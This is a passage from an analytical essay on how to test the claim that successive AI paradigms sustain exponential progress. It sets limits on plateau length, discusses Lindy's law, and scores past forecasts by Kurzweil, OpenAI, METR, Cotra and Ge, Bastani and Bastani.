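The claim should therefore pass or fail on the raw rate, with k used to judge how strongly a pass supports new paradigms as the cause. There is no comparable ratio yet for AI's help with research, because there is no agreed unit of AI labour. A defender could instead name an outside assessor and agree beforehand that an acceleration the assessor attributes mostly to AI assistance will count as evidence for stacking only if the resulting new methods also meet the definition of a paradigm set in advance.

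## Setting the longest allowed wait for a successor

A defender of the claim who has chosen a measure and a required rate of progress still has to set the longest time allowed between when one paradigm flattens and when progress returns to that rate.

### Starting the clock

One workable definition of flattening is growth below half the required rate for six months. With a required rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, METR's time horizon would count as flat if it grew by less than about 78% in six months.

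The waiting period can't be very short, because the record time horizon rises only when someone releases a better model, so it stays flat for weeks or months even when progress is healthy. Random variation also causes false alarms. If yearly growth varies by 0.7 doublings, the illustrative value used for the tolerance bands, this variation alone would push six months' growth below the threshold about 5% of the time. Over three years of half-yearly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%. That is tolerable because a false alarm only starts the waiting period, and the claim isn't falsified if growth recovers before the period ends.

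The wait should be counted from the release of the last model that kept the measure up to the required rate. Counting from the date when the judge confirms the flattening would give the defender six extra months. Naming the event in advance also stops anyone from choosing a start date that suits the data.

The allowed wait for a successor does not start while the present paradigm is still improving. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that AI capabilities were still improving rapidly, so the claim about succession remains untested on METR's measure.

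The test would also miss a very short gap. If a new method restored the old pace within three months, growth might never stay low long enough to count as flattening. The most optimistic defenders could then be right that new methods take over from old ones, but the sustained growth rate would be their only evidence.

### Stopping the clock

The wait should end when the measure is growing at the required rate again, not when a laboratory announces a successor. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from computer monitors in which the successor's first lead did not last. Liquid crystal displays first beat cathode ray tubes on screen resolution in 1996, but cathode ray tubes then retook the lead for a few years and lost it for good only in 2001.

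A new method may also need time to scale up. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product built on it. He thinks most of that time went on scaling, and that a laboratory could now give a new method enough computing power very quickly. This is plausible for methods that run well on existing chips and data, but some may not. The gap should include scaling time, however long it takes, because people who rely on the forecast care about when AI improves, not when somebody had the idea.

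A reasonable rule is to end the wait at the start of the first six months in which the measure grows at the required rate, within the tolerance already set for noise. The judge should exclude the initial jump from a new method, because otherwise a single impressive release followed by another stall could be mistaken for a return to the required rate.

Suppose the last model to keep up comes out on 1 January 2028 and the longest allowed gap is nine months. The judge could confirm the flattening in July 2028. Recovery would have to begin by 1 October, and the verdict would be clear by April 2029.

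### How the gap and the rate depend on each other

A defender can't choose the gap and the long-run rate separately. If a measure doubles every D months for T months and then stays flat for G months, its average doubling time over the whole cycle is

D(T + G) / T

With a doubling time of four months, two years of growth and one flat year, the average is 4 × 36 / 24, or six months. Other gaps after the same two years of growth give:

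| Flat months | Average doubling time | Doublings lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.5 months | 0.75 |
| 6 | 5 months | 1.5 |
| 12 | 6 months | 3 |
| 24 | 8 months | 6 |

If someone promises an average doubling time of four months but allows a flat year every three years, each paradigm would have to double the measure every 2.7 months while it was growing.

The same formula gives the longest gap that a promised average, R, leaves room for:

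G = T(R/D − 1)

The time horizon has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, while METR's long-run doubling time is 196 days, or 6.4 months. After two years at the recent pace, the time horizon could stop growing for almost 19 months and still match the long-run rate. A defender who commits only to the long-run rate therefore allows a gap of that length, even if the advance statement doesn't include one.

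Slow growth during a gap raises the average doubling time less than no growth does. If the measure keeps growing at half speed during the twelve "flat" months in the example, the average doubling time is 4.8 months instead of six. The threshold for flattening therefore affects how much a year's gap slows average growth, and a defender who picks a long gap should also pick a strict threshold.

### Waits in other technologies

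The history of other technologies might help us decide how long a gap to allow. In a 2005 study of 14 technologies, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance rose in steps separated by long plateaus instead of following S-curves. This conflicts with the view that technology advances through a series of logistic curves, but it fits the idea that progress can stop for years and then resume.

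Sood and colleagues later built a model around this pattern and called it Step And Wait. One part estimates the size of the next improvement, and the other estimates the wait before it. They gathered 804 technology-years of data on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale (for lamps, in lumens per watt). They counted any improvement, however small, as a step.

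To test the model, they held back each technology's most recent five years and tried to predict them. Step And Wait had a median error of 0.20, against 0.27 for a logistic curve and 0.45 for an exponential. Assuming no improvement for five years gave an error of 0.24, lower than that of either curve. With added information such as the number of competing technologies, Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13 and the exponential's to 0.30. In percentage terms, however, Step And Wait tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves at 7%.

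The estimated average waits between steps were long:

| Technology | Average wait between steps |
| --- | --- |
| Magnetic storage | 1.3 years |
| Fibre optics | 1.9 years |
| Wireless data transfer | 2.7 years |
| Liquid crystal displays | 3.3 years |
| Semiconductor memory | 5.0 years |
| Optical storage | 10.8 years |
| Incandescent lamps | 19.7 years |

The median wait across all 25 technologies was 4.5 years, and none had an average wait below one year. Long waits can still allow fast long-run growth. In wireless, the best product typically went 2.7 years without improving, but the estimated steps were about sixfold, so speed roughly doubled every year on average. Wireless would have repeatedly failed a test with a one-year limit on gaps, despite this growth.

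However, these are waits between improvements within one technology, whereas a gap in the stacked S-curve claim separates two paradigms. The best performance in a whole market can rise when any competing technology improves, so it may stay flat for less time than any single technology does. But an improvement to a technology that lags far behind doesn't raise the market's best performance. Converting the figures into gaps therefore requires working out which technology led in each year.

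AI may also have shorter waits. Sood and colleagues found that newer technologies improved in larger steps and after shorter waits, which they link to better tools and more researchers. When more technologies competed, waits were longer and steps were smaller, perhaps because rivals split the available money and people. They had no data on research spending, which is enormous for AI. They also ignored the cost of the products, so a lamp whose efficiency did not improve for a decade might still have become much cheaper.

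A plateau can end without a successor. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lighting stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, then improved substantially after almost 20 years and retook the lead. If scaled pre-training recovered from a stall in the same way, a defender might count the recovery as a success, while a sceptic would point out that no new paradigm had arrived. It is probably fairest to void the restored-rate test, because the old method hadn't reached its ceiling. The slow years would still count in the sustained-rate test.

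### Were the AI winters gaps?

The AI winters of 1974–80 and 1987–2000 both lasted far longer than the few months that Alexander expects, but they were periods when funding and interest fell, whereas a gap is a fall in the growth of a tracked measure. Nobody kept a broad measure of AI ability at the time, so it is unclear whether the winters were also gaps.

Chess is the best substitute. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's year-end ratings of the best program from 1984 to 2018. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady yearly gain means exponential growth in those odds. AI Impacts found "very regular progress" apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary improvement.

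The second winter falls entirely within this period and had no obvious effect on progress. But AI Impacts was looking for sudden leaps and did not test for a plateau. The best programs also used much the same method throughout the second winter, searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Their steady improvement may show only that this method kept working, which is little evidence of how quickly a successor arrives when a method stops working.

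The 2008 jump in ratings shows the risk of deciding too quickly that a successor has arrived. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved some programs to faster computers, and the new hardware seems to account for part of the gain. If ratings had been flat beforehand, a judge could easily have credited a new method with the whole gain.

The evidence for the first winter is much worse. The chess series from Our World in Data (2024) begins in 1985, after that winter, and it draws on the same Swedish ratings, so it doesn't independently confirm the later years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reproduces an earlier graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but AI Impacts, which published it, could not find the sources of the graph's numbers. The winters therefore can't be counted as gaps, but the chess record doesn't rule out that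 other parts of AI stalled for years.

### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

With so little direct evidence, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law. His nine-year wait for another advance as big as the transformer, and the 25% chance he gives it of arriving within three years, both follow from one formula. If the last such advance is A years old, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

A / (A + t)

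The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than t more years for a successor is 9/(9 + t). That chance is 75% at three years and 50% at nine, and it doesn't fall to 5% until 171 years. A defender of this view could see no progress in AI for a century without observing anything very unlikely, because the chance of a wait that long is about 8%.

The formula's expected wait also grows with each year that passes without a successor, so those years don't count strongly against the forecast. After nine more such years, the last big advance would be 18 years old, and the expected wait would be another 18 years.

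Lindy's law has more than one version, and they lead to very different deadlines. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that either the median or the average remaining time can always equal the age so far, but not both. The formula above is the median version, in which the average wait is infinite. If the average has to equal the age, the chance becomes

(A / (A + t))²

If the average wait, rather than the median, equals the paradigm's age, a nine-year-old paradigm has a median wait of 3.7 years, and the wait has a 5% chance of exceeding 31 years instead of 171. Alexander seems to describe this version in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* when he says that a process continues "on average" as long as it already has, but his numbers use the median version. Under the average version, the chance that the seven-year AI trend ends within two years would be 40%, not 22%.

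Which paradigm counts as the latest matters as much as which formula is used. If it is test-time compute, from 2024, the median version gives even odds that a successor arrives within two years and a 5% chance that it takes more than 38. If only deep learning is big enough to count, those figures become 16 and 304 years.

Why should waiting times behave like this at all? Ord shows that they can even when the thing in question never changes. Suppose a new paradigm has the same chance of arriving each year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Every year without one is evidence that the chance is low, so the expected wait grows. If every yearly rate from zero up to some maximum K is equally likely at the start, the chance of waiting more than t years is

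(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

For long waits this is close to 1/(Kt), which has the same heavy tail as the median version.

This result holds only if the rate could be almost zero. Ord notes that if the rate is certain to be above some minimum, the heavy tail eventually gives way to an exponential one, and long waits become very unlikely. For example, someone who is sure that AI researchers will find successors at a rate of at least one every two years must give a six-year wait a chance of no more than 5%. A defender with that kind of confidence can't apply Lindy's law to long waits, so a long enough wait would count against their claim.

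The astrophysicist Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993, and derived it from the assumption that people don't observe things at special moments. The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, makes the more basic objection that this derivation works only if the age is unknown. Once the age is known, a forecast depends on what the forecaster already believed about how long such things last. Gott's rule is reasonable only for something with no identifiable time scale.

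By Gott's rule, a dog has a 50% chance of living to twice its current age. In 1999 Caves tested Gott's confidence in the rule by listing 24 dogs owned by people in his department and offering to bet $1,000 against each of the six over ten years old reaching twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

Baseball is closer to the AI case, because nobody knows how long a losing run should last. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won the World Series for 99 years (they next won in 2016), so Gott's rule gave even odds that they would go another 99 without a title. If each of the 30 teams had an equal chance every year, the probability of that was 3.5%. Caves doesn't think the chances are exactly equal either, but players, managers and owners change far more often than once a century.

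AI research has its own time scales. Training runs usually take months, and new data centres take a year or more. Alexander also argues that the time between advances in a field stays roughly constant, because more researchers make up for ideas getting harder to find. He expects advances in AI to come even faster and calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound". But if advances come at roughly constant intervals, there is a typical wait, and Lindy's law no longer fits because it is meant for total ignorance. The three intervals since 2010 on his list average 4.7 years. That is a tiny sample chosen in hindsight, but it suggests that a 50-year wait is far less likely than Lindy's law implies.

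### "A few months of confusion"

Alexander's forecast of a few months of confusion doesn't strictly contradict his nine-year estimate, because the nine years start today and the few months start only when LLMs stall.

A long interval between inventions can pass without a gap in progress. If a successor arrives in 2035, the gap is zero if LLMs keep improving until then, but at least five years if they stall in 2030. The nine-year estimate is consistent with a short gap if LLMs keep improving until the next big advance, or if a smaller advance is enough to sustain progress.

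Testing the forecast of a few months requires turning it into a probability distribution. The simplest choice is memoryless, with a breakthrough equally likely in every week of the stall. If the average wait is m months, the chance of waiting more than t months is e^(−t/m). With an average of three months, the chance of a plateau longer than nine months is about 5%, and the chance of one longer than a year is e^(−4), or about 2%.

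"A few months" might also describe only the typical wait. A defender could keep the same median, about two months, but give the distribution a heavy tail like that of Lindy's law. A plateau would then have a 15% chance of lasting at least a year, and the wait that only 5% of plateaus exceed would be more than three years.

| Assumption | Median wait | Chance of more than a year | 5% point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
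| Memoryless, average of 3 months | 2 months | 2% | 9 months |
| Same median, heavy tail | 2 months | 15% | 3.3 years |
| Memoryless, average of 4.7 years | 3.2 years | 81% | 14 years |
| Lindy's law from age 9, average version | 3.7 years | 81% | 31 years |
| Lindy's law from age 9, median version | 9 years | 90% | 171 years |

The assumed distribution of waits determines whether the claim can fail within anyone's working life. Two defenders could both say "probably a couple of months" and disagree by years about when to give up. Defenders should state in advance the longest allowed gap and the chance of exceeding it if the claim is true. If a defender can't put that chance at about 5%, either the limit is too short for what the defender believes or the belief is too vague to test.

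Even a single plateau could be informative. Suppose a judge thinks laboratories either have a good successor in reserve, with an average wait of three months, or have none and face the nine-year version of Lindy's law. The judge initially considers the first possibility four times as likely as the second. A one-year plateau is about 49 times as likely if laboratories have no successor in reserve, so after seeing one, the judge should consider the second possibility about twelve times as likely as the first. A six-month plateau is only seven times as likely without a successor in reserve, and would leave the judge with roughly 36% confidence in the first possibility.

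If either of the AI winters was a true gap, waits at the time could not have followed a memoryless distribution with a three-month average, which gives a six-year wait a probability of less than one in ten billion. A defender would have to argue that today's laboratories are different because they have far more researchers and money. They may well be, but the argument depends on how many usable ideas they have in reserve, which outsiders can't count.

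The limit must also allow for the number of successions in the test. If a true claim has a 5% chance of failing at each succession, it has about a 23% chance of failing at least once in five. To keep the overall risk at 5%, a defender who expects waits averaging three months should allow about 14 months for each gap. Nine months is enough if the test is likely to include only one succession.

The length of the wait can also refute a forecast of a long plateau. Someone who predicts that AI will stall for at least five years after LLMs flatten is wrong if the required rate returns after two, even if the new method later proves to have a low ceiling. They can't rely on Lindy's law either, because its median version implies a 36% chance that a successor to the transformer will arrive within five years.

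## Past forecasts judged by these criteria

Most well-known forecasts of exponential progress, or of its end, didn't specify how long a successor paradigm could take to arrive before the forecast counted as wrong. But several named a measure and a rate or a date, which is enough to judge at least part of what they predicted.

### Kurzweil's sixth paradigm

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, from the mechanical calculators of 1900 to the personal computers of the late 1990s. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points curve upwards slightly even on a logarithmic plot. Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year when he wrote the essay.

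Kurzweil picked the machines and the paradigms in hindsight, so the chart is weak evidence that the trend will continue. But he also predicted that Moore's law would end "no later than the year 2019", with another technology ready to take over. In 2001 he listed several candidates, including circuits made of carbon nanotubes, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he named three-dimensional molecular computing as the sixth paradigm. He also expected that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain.

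The forecast gives a measure, a rate, a date for the end of the old paradigm and a named successor, and it allows no gap between the two paradigms. Most later defenders of the stacked S-curve claim have offered less than this.

The forecast rate turned out to be much too high. In Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. That is a 17-fold improvement over a decade, compared with 1,000-fold for doubling every year.

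The 2023 target was also missed, by a factor that depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card, went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599 and performs about 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Per $1,000, that falls short of the target by a factor of almost 400. If we count the less precise 8-bit operations that AI models can often use, the factor is about 50. Kurzweil never specified the type of calculation, so a defender could choose the 8-bit figure.

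Molecular computing hasn't replaced silicon integrated circuits. In 2019, engineers at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 carbon nanotube transistors, but commercial computers still run on silicon. Chipmakers now stack memory in layers, and a defender of Kurzweil's prediction could call that three-dimensional computing, or call graphics chips the sixth paradigm. Either move would rescue the prediction by changing its definitions, which Lakatos objected to. Strictly, though, the prediction about a successor is void, because integrated circuits kept improving after 2019 and the test of succession never started. Kurzweil's prediction of a sustained rate failed.

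The physicist Theodore Modis objected in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural processes that look exponential always turn out to be S-curves. This would apply to the whole series of paradigms as well as to each one. Modis added that once a quantity starts to fall behind an exponential, it can grow only about tenfold more. This is correct for a logistic curve, which has reached 10% of its ceiling when it is 10% below the matching exponential. But the rule is useful only if we already know that the curve is logistic and that the shortfall isn't noise.

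Modis's general objection has no date, so it can't be scored. He also gave examples of trends that were already slowing, and one was a poor example. He wrote that the number of Internet users had stopped growing for the time being, but it has since more than doubled.

### The airspeed record

Nobody seems to have staked much on a forecast of the airspeed record, but we can easily work out how one would have done. A Gloster Meteor, an early jet fighter, set a record of 975 km/h in November 1945, and a Lockheed YF-12 reached 3,331 km/h in May 1965. The record doubled about every 11 years over that period, through several generations of jet engine.

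Someone who extended that line in 1965 would have expected a record of about 6,800 km/h by the summer of 1976. The closely related SR-71 set a record that July of 3,530 km/h, which was only 6% above the 1965 figure and still stands. If the old trend had continued, the record would now be roughly 160,000 km/h, about four times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

The verdict depends on the rules for the record, which exclude rocket planes. In 1967 the X-15, an air-launched rocket plane, flew at 7,274 km/h. If it had counted, the record would have stayed ahead of the line until about 1977. Rockets were, in a sense, an early successor to the jet engine, but they were useless for most of what people want aeroplanes to do. A defender who had not decided in advance whether rockets counted could have claimed either a success or an exemption, whichever was convenient.

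Engineers still had ideas for faster aircraft after 1976. In 2004 NASA's X-43A, an uncrewed aircraft with an air-breathing engine called a scramjet, flew at almost ten times the speed of sound for about ten seconds. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the stall to a lack of economic and regulatory will, and Alexander suggests that a smart economist could have predicted it. This explanation weakens his argument that laboratories will get past a stall quickly because they have spare ideas, since they also need someone to pay for turning an idea into a working system. AI companies currently have far more reason to pay than air forces had in 1976, but a forecast that depends on continued funding should include that funding as a condition.

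### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute* for OpenAI. They estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon end, but they did not promise that it would last.

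If we treat the 3.4-month doubling time as a forecast anyway, it failed quickly. By May 2020, about 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training runs should have used more than 500 times as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero did. GPT-3, which OpenAI described that month and which was among the largest known runs of its time, used only about twice as much.

A later paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022), covered many more systems, 123 in all, and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. Growth was still exponential and very fast, but much slower than the earlier estimate of 3.4 months implied. Over five years, doubling every six months gives a 1,000-fold increase, while doubling every 3.4 months gives a 200,000-fold increase.

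A trend drawn through record-holders depends heavily on where it ends. If AlphaGo Zero, the last point, used ten times as much computing power as a typical leading system of its day, correcting for that would lengthen the doubling time between the two endpoints from 3.4 months to 4.1.

The failure is weak evidence about AI's abilities, because computing power is an input. GPT-3 was a large step forward, though its training run was barely bigger than the 2017 record. Anyone tracking progress by the size of training runs would have recorded flattening between the 2017 system and GPT-3, while methods were improving.

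### Forecasts on METR's measure

In March 2025, METR extrapolated its seven-month doubling time and predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. At that pace, the horizon would have been just under seven hours by November 2026.

The actual figure was far higher than forecast. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If the length of these tasks keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, it will reach a month of work in mid-2027, almost three years before METR's deadline.

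So far, then, the seven-month extrapolation has passed as a minimum rate, but it is borderline as a constant rate. With the earlier illustrative noise of 0.7 doublings and six years of past data, the upper limit for the first year is about 3.2 doublings. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon rose from 50 minutes to about 12 hours, or 3.8 doublings, which is above that limit. But the 12-hour figure comes from METR's newer tasks, and converting it to the original scale reduces the rise to about 3.1 doublings, just below the limit. METR had not said in 2025 how to handle a change of tasks, so either side could choose the figure that supported its view.

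Greenblatt's fast scenario missed by a wide margin at first. It implied an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but the best model that month, GPT-5, managed two hours and 17 minutes. In response, he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He also noted that even the modest speed-up in 2025 might have been a one-off jump from one model, o3.

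Yet the horizon passed eight hours only about six months later, with Opus 4.6. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a later post also from Redwood Research, puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. The estimate was then slightly above where Greenblatt had started. He was right to lower it when the date passed, but one missed date was not much evidence about where progress would be three years on. A scenario that arrives six months late fails a test with a deadline, but it is very different from a plateau.

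In the same August post, Greenblatt predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. That implied a time horizon of roughly 15 hours by November 2026, well below the working week that METR's update reported. He expected METR's tasks to become unreliable beyond about eight hours, and asked readers to imagine an extension with longer tasks of the same kind. This was sensible, but it doesn't settle how to judge the forecast if the real extension differs from the imagined one. The Redwood post's author expects a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Nobody could test this forecast properly, because timing people on a representative set of such tasks would take too long.

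Cotra's forecast of January 2026 is the easiest of these to score. It predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by midnight on 31 December. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. These percentiles matter because a forecaster who gives only a median can claim that almost any result was close.

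On 5 March, Cotra wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. She no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that by the end of the year they would succeed half the time at tasks of more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

By 20 November the best estimate was about 40 hours. Her January median was too low, and the result was near the top of her range. But her March guess now looks too high, since six more weeks at the latest doubling time would add only about 30%. She had a good reason to revise upwards, but seems to have gone too far based on one very uncertain measurement.

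Even the 40-hour estimate is too imprecise to settle a forecast about a level. The 2.3-fold timing error that ErnestScribbler considered would put the true figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, and the lower end is below Cotra's January median. Her implied rate is easier to judge. Going from five hours to 24 in a year takes one doubling about every five months, and METR measured one every 3.6 months, so progress was fairly clearly faster than she expected.

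The measure itself may also be flawed for tasks this long. Cotra points out that a month-long software project can usually be split into shorter pieces for several people, whereas a one-hour debugging job can't. If AI agents can divide up large projects well enough, a model that handles 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any size. The horizon could then rise sharply without a new paradigm, and a judge would have to decide whether that counted.

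All these forecasts are about well-specified tasks. Forecasts of AI's performance on real work look worse so far. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario implied 80%-success horizons 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Impossible tasks inflate both these ratios and his comparisons with METR, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

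### The plateau forecast of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

The Wharton team's study, the first in Alexander's list of mistaken plateau forecasts, contains two different models. The next AI release exceeded one model's forecast, but the other model needs to be judged separately.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses METR's original data on the 15 AI models that had set records, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It first fits a single three-parameter logistic curve to the time horizon by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so on this account growth had already begun to slow.

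Their second model has two parts. They argue that scaling up data and model size drove early progress until it became too expensive, and that training models to reason then kept overall growth going. A model's horizon is

h(d) = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is a logistic curve for the ability of the underlying language model, and r is a logistic curve for reasoning ability, with r set to zero for models without reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the overall scale and the size of the boost from reasoning. The team multiplies the two abilities because it thinks reasoning is of little use without a strong underlying model and makes a strong one much better.

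The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the underlying models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

#### What the theorem proves

To support the second model, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about products of logistic curves. It concerns k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance α apart, with α at least 2:

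f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and x is time. Before any technology reaches its inflection point, f grows like e^(kx). Between the first inflection point and the last, it behaves roughly like

exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

After the last one, it stays between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1.

When quantities are multiplied, their proportional growth rates add. Each technology's logistic curve grows at a rate close to 1 while it is young and close to 0 once it flattens. The product of three such curves therefore grows at a rate of about 3, then 2, then 1, and then stops. On a logarithmic plot, the line gets less steep each time a technology matures.

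This seems to contradict the stacked S-curve claim, in which the line stays straight until successors stop coming. They differ because the theorem assumes that every technology contributes its full growth rate from the beginning, even when its inflection point is decades away. Under that assumption, reasoning would have sped up AI progress as much in the 1990s as in 2025.

The model that the team fitted to the data differs because it has a "1 +" in front of the reasoning term. While r is tiny, the bracket is almost 1 and reasoning adds almost nothing. If several technologies each contributed a factor of the form 1 + γσ(x − iα), each would multiply the total by 1 + γ around the time it matured. With equal spacing and equal boosts, the total would follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot, apart from small wobbles, until the last technology flattened. So the theorem doesn't show that growth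 from successive S-curves slows down before new technologies stop arriving.

Both versions end in a plateau only because the list of technologies ends. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the plateau is "baked into" their model unless there are significant breakthroughs. They say that whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning is a question for people who know the field. A defender of the stacked claim could accept all of this and still expect the breakthrough.

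#### How well the curves fitted

The team compared five curves by their mean squared error on the 15 models. The square root of this gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Parameters | Mean squared error | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single logistic curve | 3 | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, logistic | 6 | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, flexible splines | 14 | 512 | 23 minutes |
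| Two parts, exponential | 6 | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has by far the lowest error, but these are in-sample errors, so the team measured each curve against the same data used to fit it. The comparison also favours the single curve unfairly, because it was the only one fitted by minimising this particular error. METR's exponential was fitted by minimising error in the logarithm, and the two-part models by maximising the likelihood of the successes and failures on individual tasks.

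The table is poor evidence about which shape is right, because the errors depend heavily on how the models were fitted. The two-part exponential turns into an ordinary exponential if the boost from reasoning is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly, but its mean squared error was more than eight times as large. The two-part logistic model could likewise have copied the single logistic curve, but it did much worse.

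Measuring errors in minutes also favours whichever curve fits the newest models, so a curve can score well even if it is badly wrong about everything before 2024. A 20% error on a 160-minute horizon adds about 1,000 to the total squared error, while a 100% error on a four-minute horizon adds only 16.

The dates of the inflection points also rest on little data. Apart from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended reasoning, the newest non-reasoning model in the set came out in October 2024, a month before the supposed inflection point for such models. The inflection point for reasoning is more than six months after the newest model of any kind in the set. Early data are a poor guide to where a logistic curve's inflection point will fall.

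Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses, including the in-sample comparison, the extra parameters, the different fitting methods, the untested assumption that abilities multiply, and the kinds of progress that their two components leave out. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show that forecasts of it are fragile, not to produce a rigorous forecast. The conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats that disclaimer.

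#### The verdict on each model

The single logistic curve failed almost immediately. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which in this case was June 2025. In METR's original estimates, the best models on either side of that date had time horizons of about 1.5 hours (o3) and 2.25 hours (GPT-5), so the ceiling must have been between about 3 and 4.5 hours. On the same tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is above that range.

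METR published that estimate on 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the paper's date of 9 February 2026, so the curve was already out of date when the paper appeared. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours. That is equivalent to about seven hours on the original tasks, still well above the ceiling.

The two-part model and METR's seven-month trend nearly coincide until July 2026, so earlier results can't show which is more accurate. Both were too low. The seven-month trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives a time horizon of a little over four hours for July 2026, but METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May.

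The period since July tests the predicted plateau. The reasoning curve should have been at half its ceiling in June, and the curve for the underlying models was long past its own inflection point. The combined horizon should therefore level off at a little over twice its June value, or around ten hours. METR's November figure of about a working week is four times that.

Changes in METR's tasks explain some of the excess. If the November tasks stretched the scale as much as version 1.1 did, a working week would equal about 19 hours on the original scale, which is still nearly twice the ceiling. A direct check isn't possible because METR's original chart ended with Mythos Preview in May, as Nguyen and Fithian note. Refitting the model to the same systems on the newer tasks isn't possible either, because METR re-scored only 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before. The two-part forecast has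 probably failed too, though this is less certain than the failure of the single curve.

A defender of the two-part model could also reply that a breakthrough must have occurred since the paper came out. The paper allows for this but does not define a breakthrough, apart from requiring gains on the same scale as those from reasoning. Without a definition, continued growth can always count as proof that one happened. The same problem arises when every slowdown is explained as a pause before the next paradigm.

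### Forecasts that solar power would level off

Alexander's solar example concerns the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, plotted its successive projections of how much solar capacity the world would install each year. Most were nearly flat from about the year of publication. Actual annual installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 600 in 2024, doubling every two and three-quarter years on average.

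These projections specified a measure and dates, and they were repeatedly wrong in the same direction. The agency defends them as scenarios, not forecasts, that showed what would happen under policies governments had already announced. That condition is legitimate, and governments did adopt new policies. But when the same condition fails every year, a projection that assumes it is a poor guide to what will happen.

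Growth was less regular than Alexander suggests. Installations hardly rose in 2012 or 2018. A forecaster who had predicted a plateau and counted a single flat year as confirmation could have judged the forecast correct both times, shortly before growth resumed. The length of the period used to judge a forecast therefore matters as much for a plateau as for exponential growth.

The solar record is better evidence against hasty plateau forecasts than for stacking. Most panels throughout this period used crystalline silicon, a single family of technology that kept improving and getting cheaper, so the trend did not depend on a successor.

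### The verdicts side by side

For plateau forecasts, "gap" in the table means how long growth must stay low before the forecast counts as correct.

| Forecast | Measure fixed beforehand? | Rate or level fixed beforehand? | Gap fixed beforehand? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
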